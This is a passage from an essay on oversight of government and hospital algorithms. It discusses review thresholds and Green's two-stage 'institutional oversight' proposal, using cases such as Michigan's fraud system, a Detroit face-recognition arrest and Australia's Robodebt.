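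An organisation could decide in advance what result would bring reviewers back. Under the ICO's guidance, organisations should document accuracy targets and tolerances, and consider manual review when automated decisions fall below them. Vara's monitor applies the same idea to hospitals, and the first time it returns a site to full reading will be a valuable test. One advantage of such a rule over a manager's judgement is that nobody has to argue for the spending after the savings are already in the budget.

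### Evidence before use

All these substitutes begin once a system is running. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments should demand evidence earlier. Green examined 41 laws and policies that call for people to oversee government software and found that they assume people can do this reliably, which most research contradicts. Worse, the promise of a human check can make a bad system look acceptable and shift blame to the employee who uses it.

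Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a faulty face-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose the system more responsible than the detectives who relied on it.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, the agency must justify the system in writing. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software is. For the rest, the agency must show that the software is reliable and consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. If the software is reliable and individual circumstances matter little, it can handle most of the decision-making, and too much human involvement may make decisions worse. If the software is unreliable and individual circumstances matter a lot, people should decide alone. In cases between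 these two, people should decide without the software unless research shows that it helps them.

If the agency plans to have people check the software, it must also test whether they can, first with volunteers and then with the staff who will do the job. It must also plan to monitor those staff afterwards. In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

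Michigan's fraud system would have had difficulty passing the first stage, because it could not determine intent and a trial on a few hundred old cases would probably have shown that it was averaging wages.

The proposal's testing and public approval take time, and if the existing process is slow or unfair, people suffer from it while they wait. Laboratory tests can also mislead, because reviewers who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention than they will in routine work two years later. Green's monitoring plan deals with part of this problem, but only if the agency keeps sampling cases at random after approval. The proposal covers only governments, so lenders, shops and platforms would need a different rule.

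Public approval is also only as good as the information behind it. Australian officials had legal advice against Robodebt's averaging but left it out of the proposal they sent to the Cabinet committee. A duty to publish the evidence would have let outsiders question the scheme's legality and arithmetic before the first letter went out. It would not have stopped an official willing to mislead them, so someone outside the agency would also need the power to inspect its files and rerun its tests.
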